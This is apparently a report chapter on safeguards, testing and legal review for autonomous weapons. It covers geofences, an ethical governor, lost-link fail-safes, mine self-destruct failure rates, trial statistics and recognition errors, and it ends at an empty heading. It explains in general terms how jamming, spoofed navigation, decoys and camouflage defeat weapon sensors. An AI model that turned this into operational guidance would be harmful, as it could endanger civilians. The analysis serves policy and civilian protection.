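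A geographic boundary is a shape on a stored map. Before each attack, the weapon compares the target's position with the map and holds fire if the target is outside the boundary. The calculation is simple, but the position may be wrong. Satellite navigation signals are weak, so an enemy can jam or imitate them, and a weapon with a false position can misjudge whether a target is inside the boundary. Jamming doesn't affect gyroscopes and accelerometers, but their errors grow the longer the weapon flies. A carefully designed weapon tracks its likely position error and locks the trigger once that error exceeds the distance to the boundary. Designers must also allow for the size of the blast, since a warhead that explodes 10 metres inside the boundary can kill people outside it.

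Boulanin and colleagues suggest marking schools, hospitals and places where civilians are likely to be as no-strike areas on the same map. These markings protect only places that existed when the map was drawn, so they would not cover a clinic that opened in a basement a week later.

A ban on learning after release is also easy to build in. Engineers store the target recogniser in memory that the weapon cannot rewrite, so a drone in the field runs exactly the software that its makers tested. The frozen recogniser can still fail unpredictably on a scene unlike anything in its training images. Crews can also change the software between flights, and the US Department of Defense requires tests to confirm that they can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy with new data. This requirement is sensible because crews need to correct errors and respond to new decoys, but it means that a weapon that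 never learns in flight may still behave differently from week to week.

All these limits need protection against tampering. The processor can reject software that lacks the owner's cryptographic signature, and a sealed case can erase the stored keys if someone opens it. These measures hinder hackers, thieves and crews who want a wider boundary than their commander allowed, but they don't restrain the army that holds the signing key.

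Ordinary engineering can supply all the limits described so far, though the boundary is a partial exception because it depends on reliable position data. None of these limits requires the weapon to interpret what it sees.

### Recognising the target

A target profile requires interpretation, but designers can narrow it by requiring several features at once. A drone that requires both the shape of a tank and the heat of a running engine will mistake fewer other objects for tanks than one that requires only the shape. But it will miss tanks with cold engines, so an army that is losing ground has a reason to loosen the profile.

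Enemies can defeat a narrow target profile by disguising real tanks or by building decoys with the shape and heat of a tank. Even a perfect match may not establish that an attack is lawful, since a tank still matches the profile when its crew is climbing out to surrender.

The cruder limits help most where recognition is weak. Suppose a recogniser wrongly accepts one civilian vehicle in a thousand. It will very probably make no mistake over a forest track that five civilian cars use that day, but it would make about five over a motorway with 5,000 civilian vehicles. A smaller area and a shorter search reduce the number of civilian vehicles the drone examines, and a cap of one attack means at most one of the five mistakes can kill anybody.

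### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, who argues that robots might obey the law of war better than soldiers do, designed a more ambitious limit called the ethical governor. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. One part of the robot's software proposes an attack, and the governor sits between that part and the trigger. Arkin's 2009 book describes two kinds of coded constraint: prohibitions, such as a rule against attacking hospitals, and obligations, such as an order to destroy the artillery in a certain valley. Simplified, the check works like this:

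1. The trigger starts out locked.
2. The governor collects the available evidence about the target and its surroundings.
3. If the attack would break any prohibition, the trigger stays locked.
4. If no obligation calls for the attack, the trigger also stays locked.
5. Otherwise the governor estimates the civilian harm from each available weapon and firing position, and looks for the option that achieves the aim with the least harm. It unlocks the trigger only if the remaining harm is acceptable given the importance of the target.

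Arkin and colleagues tested the governor in simulation. One scenario was based on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, in which American forces spotted suspected Taliban gathered at a cemetery and held their fire. The governor blocked the simulated attack because a coded rule protected cemeteries. But the simulation specified that the place was a cemetery and the people were fighters, and a real drone would have to determine both.

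Proportionality is much harder to code than a boundary, which needs only a position and a line. A proportionality check needs estimates of civilian harm and military advantage, and a rule for deciding when the harm is excessive. Software can calculate roughly what a bomb would do to a building, but a camera cannot count the people inside. The military advantage may not be visible at all. A bridge can be vital while an enemy column is approaching and worth very little once the column has crossed, and the people who know where the column is may be at a distant headquarters.

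Lawyers have no agreed scale for the final comparison, so the programmers would have to invent one. In Arkin's design, people tell the system how important a target is, which means they make much of the proportionality judgement themselves, perhaps hours before an attack and without seeing who is standing beside the target.

The governor could still be useful as a filter, because it can block an attack that breaks a clearly written rule if the information from its sensors is correct. But if the recogniser labels a bus as a troop carrier, the weapon could destroy the bus even when every later step works perfectly. A second sensor that fails for different reasons would probably help more with that kind of error than extra rules.

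### When jamming cuts the link

An abort command lets a supervisor call off an attack. It is a good safeguard for a ship's gun wired to the control room, but over a radio it needs a working link and enough time. Boulanin and colleagues report that the delay between an operator's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes. A drone diving at 40 metres per second from 400 metres away hits in ten seconds. If the picture takes two seconds to arrive and the command takes two more to return, the supervisor has six seconds to notice a child and react.

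A drone is most likely to lose its link to its supervisor near the target, because that is where the enemy puts its jammers. Even if the link works for fifty minutes of an hour's flight, the supervisor can't stop the attack if the missing ten minutes are the ones over the target.

Armies often want autonomy because they expect jamming. If an army buys a weapon for that reason, assessments of its safety at the target should not rely on the abort command. Jamming can affect landmines as well as drones. According to Military Times' *Army researchers building ‘smart’ landmines for future combat* (2019), a US Army official warned that a well-equipped enemy would probably jam the radio signals that control some American minefields.

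People can sometimes shut a weapon down by hand. As Scharre notes, the 2012 directive let certain supervised defensive weapons skip senior review only if people were stationed with them, partly so that someone could switch off a malfunctioning weapon. The 2023 version dropped this condition. A gun can now defend a base from some distance away without that review, but switching it off may require a working network connection.

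Relying on an abort command alone is dangerous because the attack goes ahead if the message does not arrive. Engineers can instead make the weapon lock its trigger unless it keeps receiving permission. The enemy can then stop the attack by jamming the signal, so the designers have to decide in advance what the weapon should do when it receives no signal.

| Response to a lost link | Cost to the mission | Risk to civilians | What an enemy can exploit |
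|---|---|---|---|
| Abort: land, ditch or self-destruct at once | High; even a brief accidental interruption can waste the weapon | Low at the target, but the weapon may come down on people or fail to explode | A cheap jammer becomes a defence, and its position influences where the weapon falls |
| Return to a safe point | High, though the army keeps the weapon if it has enough fuel | Low if navigation works; an armed weapon still has to fly home and land | Jamming repels the attack; false navigation signals may divert the weapon; an observer may follow it to its crew |
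| Continue against a target that an operator has approved | Low for fixed targets, higher for moving ones | Moderate; civilians may arrive after the approval, and nobody can call off the strike | The enemy can move the target, substitute a decoy or bring civilians close |
| Continue searching for new targets | Lowest | Highest; nobody can correct a recognition error before the strike | Decoys and false signals can attract attacks, and jamming removes the supervisor who might have spotted them |

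Letting a drone continue against an approved target after its link fails is often a good compromise when the target is a fixed military object. Moving targets are more difficult. Suppose an operator approves an attack on a particular lorry, the link fails, and the lorry disappears behind trees for a minute. At 60 kilometres per hour, it could be a kilometre away. The wider the drone searches for it, the more likely it is to attack some other lorry. Like the swarm pursuing scattered tanks, the drone has gone from attacking a chosen target to searching for a type of target.

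Approval of a target should expire, sooner for one that can move, such as a lorry, than for a fixed one, such as a radar station. The weapon's response to a lost link can also depend on the stage of the flight. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that a weapon may need less supervision on the way to the target area than when it is armed and searching there. A reasonably designed weapon might return if the link fails before anyone has approved a target, continue briefly after approval, and otherwise come down over ground that the planners have checked. Continuing to search without a link is hard to defend unless the planners have good reason to believe that no civilians are present, as they might over open sea.

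American policy used to rule out part of this last option. Under the 2012 directive, in the passage reproduced by Lawfare, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that lost communications could attack only targets an authorised operator had already selected. The 2023 version has no such clause. A weapon designed to start choosing targets when its link fails would still have an autonomous mode, so it would normally need senior approval, which is a weaker barrier than a prohibition.

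The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, would restore the clause and extend it to autonomous weapons. It forbids attacks on individual targets, groups or "general classes" that no operator has previously selected. This wording may leave a gap, because an operator could arguably comply by selecting "tanks" before launch. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), calls for fail-safes that allow manual control of a jammed weapon, but only "when appropriate given system design". Manual control is impossible for a distant drone that has lost every link.

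### The record of self-destructing munitions

Armies have used self-destruction for decades in mines and in the bomblets that cluster munitions scatter, so it has a longer combat record than most fail-safes. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how American scatterable mines work. At launch, an electronic signal starts a timer, which crews set to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The mine then tests its own circuits, and about 0.5% fail the test and explode immediately. The rest should explode by the end of the set period. If one does not, its battery should run down within 120 days, leaving the mine unable to trigger itself.

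The Pentagon told GAO that its self-destructing mines destroyed themselves 99.99% of the time. US forces reported using about 118,000 of them in the 1991 Gulf War, so at that rate about 12 should have failed. A contractor clearing one of seven sectors in Kuwait reported 1,977 failures. The Army's field manual gave a failure rate of 2 to 5%, which would mean about 2,400 to 5,900 failures across the war. The contractor's count fits the manual's rate far better than the Pentagon's.

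The Pentagon disputed the count, and the data have a serious flaw. The contractor listed 746 failed mines of one artillery-fired anti-tank type, although US forces reported firing only 432. The Department of Defense also complained that GAO had confused landmines with other unexploded munitions. But GAO says the Pentagon offered no alternative figures, and a Pentagon mine official who visited the clearance work had considered the contractor's records accurate. Counting only the air-dropped Gator mines avoids the worst discrepancy. The contractor found 1,046 of them, which is nearly 1% of all the Gators that US forces reported using and about ninety times the number expected at the official failure rate. Some officials suggested that US forces had used many more mines than they reported, which would lower the failure rate but would also mean that the records of mine use were unreliable.

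Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a failure. The Pentagon's tests of almost 67,000 mines over 14 years left no *live* mines, and a Department of Defense question-and-answer page puts the chance that a mine remains active after its set period at 6 in a million. A mine with a dead battery is not active in that sense, but it still contains explosive. *Dangerous dud rate*, by the mine-clearance group Norwegian People's Aid, shows how much the definition matters. If 350 of 5,000 bomblets fail to explode and only 35 of those are armed, the failure rate is 7% but the "dangerous dud rate" is 0.7%. Former employees of the contractor in Kuwait treated every failed mine as hazardous, and some believed they had seen Gators explode on their own more than a year after the war.

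American policy still depends on these mechanisms. In a December 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted geographic restrictions on mines that are supposed to disarm themselves, according to Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. Images suggest that US forces may have dropped Gators in or near populated areas of Iran in March 2026, according to the *Landmine Monitor*, an annual report by campaigners against mines, as cited in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). Age may make failures more likely. Military Times reported in 2019 that many American mines with a shelf life of about 20 years were more than 30 years old.

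Cluster bomblets show that a fail-safe can fail more often than claimed. The M85 bomblets that Israel fired into southern Lebanon in 2006 each had an impact fuze and a self-destruct device in case the fuze failed. Most published claims put the failure rate below 1%, but *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) reports rates of 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% at the three surveyed sites with good enough data.

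If an impact fuze and a backup each fail one time in ten for unrelated reasons, both should fail only one time in a hundred. But King and colleagues found that the M85's failures were often related. Many of the unexploded bomblets were damaged before arming, as they left the shell or collided in the air, and this damage disabled both the fuze and the backup. Tests had largely failed to reveal the problem, partly because hard ground at the test sites set off the impact fuze, so the backup was rarely needed.

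Drone designers can make the same mistake. If the flight computer also runs the timer, the boundary check and the self-destruct routine, a single crash can disable all three. A separate circuit with its own battery and clock adds weight and expense, but it can lock the trigger when the flight computer fails. A drone maker can probably afford better electronics than the maker of a 300-gram bomblet, which is a reason to expect more reliable safeguards but doesn't show that drones have them.

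A low failure rate is also less reassuring when many weapons are used. Norwegian People's Aid calculates in its *Notice of Re-release* that a failure rate of only 1% would still have left about 40,000 unexploded bomblets in southern Lebanon. If 10,000 drones a month had to shut themselves down and 99% did so correctly, 100 a month would not. Some of those would lie unexploded in fields, and others might still be searching for targets.

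## Testing the weapon before it is used

Tests on hard ground largely missed the M85 bomblet's main fault. This problem is worse for autonomous weapons, because much subtler changes than from hard ground to soft soil can cause errors in software that recognises targets.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing while engineers are still building the weapon, and its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers later trials under realistic combat conditions. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that researchers in Denmark compiled with 49 specialists, adds advice on decisions that come before testing. Together, the three documents suggest a sequence: stating the conditions of intended use, setting failure limits, testing the components, running simulations, running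 live trials, attacking the weapon as an enemy would, and retesting after every change.

### From intended use to retesting

Testers need to know where, when and against what the army intends to use the weapon. For a drone that hunts tanks, the answer might be farmland, in daylight, from May to September, against two models of tank. The AutoPractices Project recommends setting these limits before development starts, along with how long crews may use the weapon before someone retests it. Nobody can interpret later test results without knowing the intended conditions of use. The Pentagon's guidebook lists vague, inconsistent and untestable requirements among the main obstacles to testing autonomy. For example, a requirement that a weapon "operates safely in complex terrain" is untestable because no result could contradict it.

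A failure limit is the highest rate of a particular failure that the army will accept. Missing a tank and attacking a tractor need separate limits, since designers can usually reduce one error by allowing more of the other. Each limit also needs a clear unit, because one mistake per 1,000 civilian vehicles means at least one mistake on about 18% of flights if the drone examines 200 such vehicles per flight. Engineers can measure these rates but cannot decide which are tolerable. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) found that the Pentagon's core rules for acquiring software are less specific about acceptance limits for AI than its supplementary guidance.

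Component tests check each part separately. Testers run the timer on a bench and the target recogniser on stored images. Under the Pentagon manual, developers and testers share one set of test images, but the testers also keep an independent set that the developers never see. This second set includes unfamiliar conditions and deliberately faulty inputs. Developers who had seen it could tune the recogniser to it, even unintentionally.

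Testers can run a recogniser on tens of thousands of images in an afternoon, so component tests are good at showing which vehicles it confuses, but they cannot show how the whole weapon behaves. The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical scores for parts and systems may not reflect how they perform in operations. A recogniser that does well on sharp photographs may do badly with a vibrating camera, or after engineers shrink it to run on the drone's processor.

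Simulation lets testers try things that are too dangerous or rare to stage, such as a crowd stepping into the road two seconds before impact. They can run thousands of variations overnight. If the simulated drone attacks a bus, they have probably found a real defect cheaply. If it never does, they know only that nothing went wrong in the conditions the programmers simulated, which may not include low sun glaring off a wet road. Testers can check the simulator by repeating some of its scenarios with the real weapon. Where the results disagree, they should distrust the simulator's other results too.

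Live trials test the real weapon, with an inert warhead, over real vehicles on a range. They expose it to dust, heat, vibration and radio noise, and can reveal failures that nobody thought to simulate. But live trials are slow and costly, the range has only certain kinds of terrain, and the people on it are staff who know a test is under way. The crew's performance needs separate tests.

A separate team should then play the enemy by jamming the radio, faking navigation signals, painting vehicles, building decoys and trying to break into the software. The team should choose its own methods, because a programme manager with a deadline has an incentive to pick attacks the weapon survives. Even if the team finds no way to defeat the weapon, this doesn't prove that the weapon is secure, since a real enemy may think of other attacks, particularly after capturing a few drones.

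The weapon needs retesting after any change to its software, sensors or intended conditions of use. If engineers retrain the recogniser to reject a new decoy, for example, the retraining also alters how it handles everything else, and it may now confuse two vehicles that it used to tell apart. Repeating the whole test programme every time is impractical, so testers run a standard set of automated tests on every update and make new test flights only for changes that affect recognition or the trigger. The automated tests catch old faults that return but can miss new ones. Monitoring the weapon in service can supply new cases to add to the tests.

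This sequence suits a weapon with a fixed recogniser and simple limits better than one that makes its own plans. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rest on eight assumptions, including that people can specify what a system should do, that it stays the same after the test, and that results for its parts can be combined into a result for the whole. They argue that agentic AI, which plans and carries out tasks in many steps, breaks these assumptions, so good test results do not justify predictions about how it will behave in the field. They studied command software rather than weapons, but a swarm that divides up its own work would raise the same problem. The Pentagon manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and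 error) until methods for testing them mature.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose that a weapon has the same probability *p* of failing in every trial, and that the trials are independent. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers want a run of successes long enough that a weapon with a failure rate of *p* would have at most a 5% chance of producing it:

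(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure rate of 1%, this is −2.9957 ÷ −0.01005, or about 298.1, so the testers need 299 trials. The number of trials needed is roughly 3 divided by *p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time at 20 trials a day |
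|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 15 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | just over 4 years |

The 95% confidence means that a weapon with a true failure rate of 1% or more would pass the 299-trial test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the weapon has a 95% chance of being safe.

Short tests prove little about a weapon's reliability. At 95% confidence, thirty flights without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 9.5%, and a weapon that fails once in 100 flights has a 74% chance of getting through all thirty. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is no more than 1% takes 299 flights without a failure, or 473 if one failure is allowed. Testers have to choose the rule in advance, because even a bad weapon will eventually pass if they keep flying until they get 299 successes in a row.

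An army can probably afford 299 test flights of a cheap drone with an inert warhead, and perhaps 2,995, but it can't afford that many tests of an expensive missile. Even a 0.1% failure rate may be too high for a weapon that an army uses in large numbers near civilians. This is a good reason to rely on safeguards such as sealed timers, which engineers can test thousands of times on a bench.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Thirty flights past the same lorry on one afternoon are not independent, because they produce similar pictures and a recogniser with fixed software always gives the same answer to the same picture. Survey statisticians correct for similar results by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials in a batch and ρ runs from 0, for unrelated results, to 1, for identical ones. Suppose testers fly 300 trials in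 ten batches of 30, each in one place on one day, and ρ is 0.5. Those 300 trials provide roughly as much evidence as 19 independent ones, which can rule out only failure rates above about 15%.

The trials must also represent battlefield conditions. A drone might fail once in 10,000 flights in clear weather but once in ten in snow. It would have a 97% chance of completing 299 summer trials without a failure, and its makers would then report a failure rate below 1%. In a winter when half its flights met snow, it would fail about 5% of the time.

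Camouflage and decoys are harder to allow for than weather, because the enemy chooses whatever works. Once soldiers find a pattern that fools the drone, they can put it on every vehicle they have, so the failures also happen together. Software updates cause a different problem, because the weapon in use is no longer the one that passed the test. Strictly speaking, the count starts again from zero after each update. If an army updates its drones every month, then by the end of a 150-day test the drones in use would be about five versions newer than the one the test began with.

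### What a new background does to recognition

Shaya (2026) measured the size of these effects in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* by training a neural network to tell apart 40 models of civilian vehicle in radar images. The training images came from two simple settings, sandstone and bare soil. The network named the right vehicle in 96.8% of images from the same settings that were held back from training. In images from factory, urban and woodland settings, it was right 22.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing.

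To find out why, Shaya blanked out the vehicles and trained the network on the background alone. It still identified the right vehicle in 75.6% of images from the familiar settings, which suggests that the original network had partly learned where each vehicle stood. That clue was misleading in new settings. When Shaya blanked out the background instead, accuracy in the new settings rose to 30.8%, so the background explains only part of the loss.

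Accuracy also fell as the radar's angle moved further from those used in training. With the amount of training data held constant, average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

Another of Shaya's experiments is more worrying for weapons. The network was trained on images of 30 of the vehicles at the angle used in the test, but on images of the other ten only at an angle 45 degrees away. It identified those ten correctly just 9% of the time, and in 89.5% of cases it misidentified them as one of the other 30. The gap in the training data therefore led to a wrong answer instead of an "unknown". Shaya suggests passing an image to a human analyst when the angle is too far from the reference data, and an autonomous weapon could hold its fire in the same situation.

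A tank-hunting drone would probably lose less accuracy than Shaya's network did, because telling tanks from cars is easier than telling 40 civilian vehicles apart, and confusing two vans may not matter if the weapon attacks neither. But testing the network only in familiar settings would have shown 96.8% accuracy and missed almost all of the loss.

Weather and poor images can similarly worsen a detector's performance. In *WiSE-OD* (2025), an infrared detector's score fell from 82.2 on the original images to 13.9 under simulated snow, but only to 54.1 when the image was out of focus. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025), one detector's scores on four sets of images ranged from 0.001 to 0.608, where 1 means that it marked exactly the right pixels.

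Different sensors also fail in different ways. *AVID* (2026) measured how well colour and infrared images distinguish birds from drones, using an estimated upper bound on the error rate. Heavy speckle noise raised the bound from 0.148 to 0.375 for colour images, but only from 0.162 to 0.222 for infrared. With one kind of blur, colour did slightly better than infrared. These digital effects only approximate real fog or snow. Carrying both sensors may help, but testers need to try the combination in each condition.

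### Deliberate deception

Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, studied cameras that guard a harbour against explosive drone boats. In 420 digital tests, patterned patches on the hull hid the boat from the camera in up to 29% of attempts, depending on the set-up. No patch made the camera label a hostile boat as harmless. An attacker could do that more simply by disguising the boat as a fishing boat, as armed groups have already done in the Red Sea.

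Reifschneider then assumed that a disguise had fooled the camera and tested a backup check based on motion. Each scenario began with the recorded track of a real, harmless vessel and ended with a simulated attack. For boats posing as pleasure craft and heading straight for the harbour at 15 to 20 knots, a check on how fast they were closing in caught 94 to 95%, while a check on speed alone caught 12%. The two checks together also flagged 4.9% of harmless vessels, and 12.3% of harmless pleasure craft. That false alarm rate might be tolerable for an alarm that sends someone to look, but a gun that fired at every flagged boat would kill many innocent people.

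Mixing recorded traffic with simulated attacks is a sensible compromise between simulation and live trials. The ordinary boats behave realistically, and the defence can be tested without driving an explosive boat at a harbour. However, the method leaves out how a real attacker would respond to the defence, and all of Reifschneider's tests were digital.

Evidence from physical tests is more limited. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) projected real scenes onto a whiteboard and placed in them an 18-centimetre model car camouflaged to fool a vehicle detector. The detector missed the car in every sample, but there were only a few samples, and a model car indoors differs greatly from a tank in a field.

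These studies offer better evidence that an enemy can hide a target than that a printed pattern can make a detector mistake one thing for another. Even hiding a tank could endanger civilians, because a drone that fails to detect the tank may keep searching and attack something else. Testers should therefore let a deceived weapon finish its mission instead of ending the trial when it overlooks the target.

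### What self-driving cars can teach

Self-driving cars have a much larger public record than autonomous weapons. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, sorted California's 2023 self-driving car crashes into four groups. In half of the crashes, the car braked hard, possibly because it detected an obstacle that was not there, and the vehicle behind hit it. Another 33% involved unexpected behaviour by other people, 10% involved something the car failed to detect, and 7% involved bad planning. Developers had anticipated only the last two problems, which accounted for 17% of the crashes, while the others emerged on real roads.

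In San Francisco, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her. It then failed to detect that she was underneath and pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Each manoeuvre was reasonable on its own, and a simulation would have caught the problem only if someone had thought to include a person under the car.

Cummings concludes that simulation alone cannot prepare AI for use in weapons, and that governments should pay for physical test ranges. The evidence from self-driving car crashes supports that conclusion, though the numbers warrant some caution. The largest group of crashes involves only possible false detections, and some of those cars may have braked for a good reason. The numbers are also shares of crashes, so they don't show how often the cars crash per mile or whether human drivers would do better.

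Autonomous weapons differ from self-driving cars in several ways, most of which make the weapons harder to test. A weapon faces an organised enemy looking for its weaknesses, while a car faces other drivers who are at worst careless. Cars accumulate experience every day, and American regulators require companies to report crashes that happen while the automation is engaged. Armies seldom use their weapons in peacetime and keep most failures secret. A remote operator can also help a car that cannot handle a situation, but not a drone whose communications are jammed.

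Designers can make an attack drone far more cautious than a self-driving car, because a drone that holds its fire usually only wastes a flight, whereas a car that stops suddenly can cause a crash. They can't do this with a missile-defence gun, whose crew may die if it does nothing. Some weapons also have easier tasks than driving in city traffic, such as recognising warships on open sea.

Armies should not look for a weapon's faults by using it in towns, the way car companies found many of their cars' faults on public roads. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing on software that helps people choose targets, argues that armies must not use the battlefield as a substitute for testing, and that withdrawing a bad system afterwards is not enough. It also warns that data from one war may be a poor guide to another. The argument against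 testing in battle applies at least as strongly to autonomous weapons, where nobody checks the target before the attack.

### Who checks the tests

Independent testers matter because programme managers are under pressure to deliver on time. In the United States, Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee realistic testing of new weapons. The office issued the 2024 manual on testing AI and autonomous systems.

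Five months later, in May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that it went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. Hegseth said the order would remove redundant work and save $300 million a year. By January 2026 the number of posts had risen to 45, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, partly because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended.

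The biggest gap is in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route that skips some of the usual steps and aims to finish within five years. GAO found in a June 2026 audit that the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 efforts on this route in February 2026, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Congress had given the office $10.6 million in 2024 specifically to expand this work, but the office's legal mandate does not explicitly include the fast route. Staff told GAO that the armed services could use the route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests.

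The other 95 or so efforts may still have been tested, since the armed services have their own test organisations and the central office mostly approves plans and checks results. Many of the programmes are not autonomous weapons, and GAO warned of a risk without identifying a weapon that had reached troops with a hidden fault. Still, the central office oversees only about one in seven fast programmes, so most go without its outside check.

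The loss of expertise may matter more for autonomous weapons than the number of posts cut. Staff reported gaps in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and false signals, and Defense News says the reorganisation closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies. The reorganisation also removed deputy directors who ranked roughly equal to a two-star general, and a junior official will find it harder to tell a general that a favoured drone has failed.

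Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. By the end of July 2026, its unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, according to a letter from members of Congress released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

### Whether slow testing costs lives

Hegseth defends faster procurement by saying that the Pentagon intends to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", Defense News reports. The argument deserves to be taken seriously, because a gun that shoots down attack drones protects nobody while it sits on a test range. If the gun would save ten soldiers a month, six extra months of testing would cause a net loss of life unless the tests prevented at least sixty deaths. An army that is losing ground may reasonably prefer an imperfect weapon to none.

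One reply is that weapons are often late for reasons other than testing. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that major American programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. Of 40 programmes that entered the fast route between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technology, and cutting tests would not make that technology work sooner. But GAO's summary does not show how much of the 12 years is spent on testing, and *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* reports that an earlier GAO report attributed some of the delay to testing problems.

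That report, from December 2025, recommended involving testers early and testing in repeated rounds, so that engineers learn about faults while they are still cheap to fix. According to GAO, the Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. CNAS suggests that range safety policies could also take account of the lower risk to human life when there is no crew on board. Changes like these would shorten testing without reducing the number of trials.

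How much testing a weapon needs before use also depends on who bears the risk. Soldiers gain most from early delivery, while civilians near the target suffer from many of the recognition errors and have no say in the schedule. An army could reasonably deploy a supervised gun early if it only fires at incoming missiles over the sea, and keep testing it in service. It needs far more evidence before deploying a drone that searches a town for vehicles, because the drone's mistakes are likely to kill civilians and the army can often use a weapon with a human operator instead.

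## Reviewing the weapon's legality

Tests can show how often a weapon attacks the wrong target, but lawyers have to decide whether an army may lawfully use a weapon with that record. Most states have a treaty duty to decide this before the weapon reaches their troops.

### What Article 36 requires

The duty to review a weapon comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that more than 170 states have joined. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state must not field a weapon if its use would be prohibited in all circumstances, and must restrict how its forces use the weapon if only some uses would be prohibited. "New" means new to that state, so an army buying a twenty-year-old missile for the first time has to review it.

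Article 36 also covers "means" and "methods" of warfare. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) classifies software that proposes targets for people to approve as a means, and attacking with swarms of drones as a method.

States can choose who reviews a weapon's legality. Lawand (2006) compared national procedures for the ICRC in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*. Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden used committees, while Australia and the United States each assigned the reviews to a senior military lawyer. In Britain, serving military lawyers carry out the reviews, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK weapon reviews*.

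The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but both review new weapons as national policy. The American system dates from 1974, three years before the protocol. The US government says that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law", the unwritten law that binds states whatever treaties they have signed. It still has good reason to review weapons, because other rules forbid it to use unlawful ones and it is much cheaper to find a legal problem before buying 10,000 drones than after. Buchan argues that every state's general duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law already requires it to review a weapon before fielding it, though not during early research.

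The American policy is easier to change than a treaty obligation, and it is also narrower. It covers weapons and weapon systems but not methods of warfare in general, so a new swarm tactic that uses an already approved drone might not get a review.

### The steps of a review

The reviewer starts with a description of the weapon. According to Lawand's guide, this description should cover the weapon's purpose, how it does damage, how accurate and reliable its targeting is, how large an area it affects, and whether its users can limit its effects in time and space. The reviewer considers only the weapon's normal or expected use, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon against civilians. This limit is sensible, but it makes the description very important. If the ministry describes a drone as a weapon for open country and the army later flies it over suburbs, nobody has reviewed that use.

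Reviewers next check the weapon against specific prohibitions, such as those on poison, chemical weapons and blinding lasers. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, so the result of this step usually depends on the warhead. One exception is a munition that lies on the ground and explodes when a person approaches. It may well be an anti-personnel mine, whatever software it runs, and most states have banned those.

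The reviewer then applies the general rules. One forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, which means injuring combatants more severely than the military purpose justifies. Autonomy rarely affects this, because a warhead does the same damage whether a person or a machine chose the target. Another rule forbids inherently indiscriminate weapons, meaning those that nobody can direct at a specific military objective or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. This rule is easy to satisfy. Even a drone that often mistakes tractors for tanks could pass, because an army could use it lawfully in a desert without tractors.

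Lawand also says reviewers should consider "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience", phrases from a provision called the Martens clause. Under this clause, reviewers could consider the argument that machines should not decide to kill people. Buchan replies that states have not treated the clause as a separate test, and that it only helps in interpreting other rules.

Because the standard for approval is low, much of a review's value comes from the conditions the reviewer attaches to an approval. Buchan imagines a robot vehicle armed with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but poorly at high speed over rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can approve the vehicle and give commanders a checklist of conditions suitable for its use.

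Lawand recommends writing the conditions into the rules of engagement or the weapon's operating procedures, because a checklist that stays in a ministry's files does not protect anyone. The conditions should be specific enough for a commander to follow and an investigator to check later. "Use only in daylight, inside an area that reconnaissance has checked within the past hour" is specific enough, but "use only where civilians are unlikely to be present" leaves the commander to guess.

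### What autonomy changes

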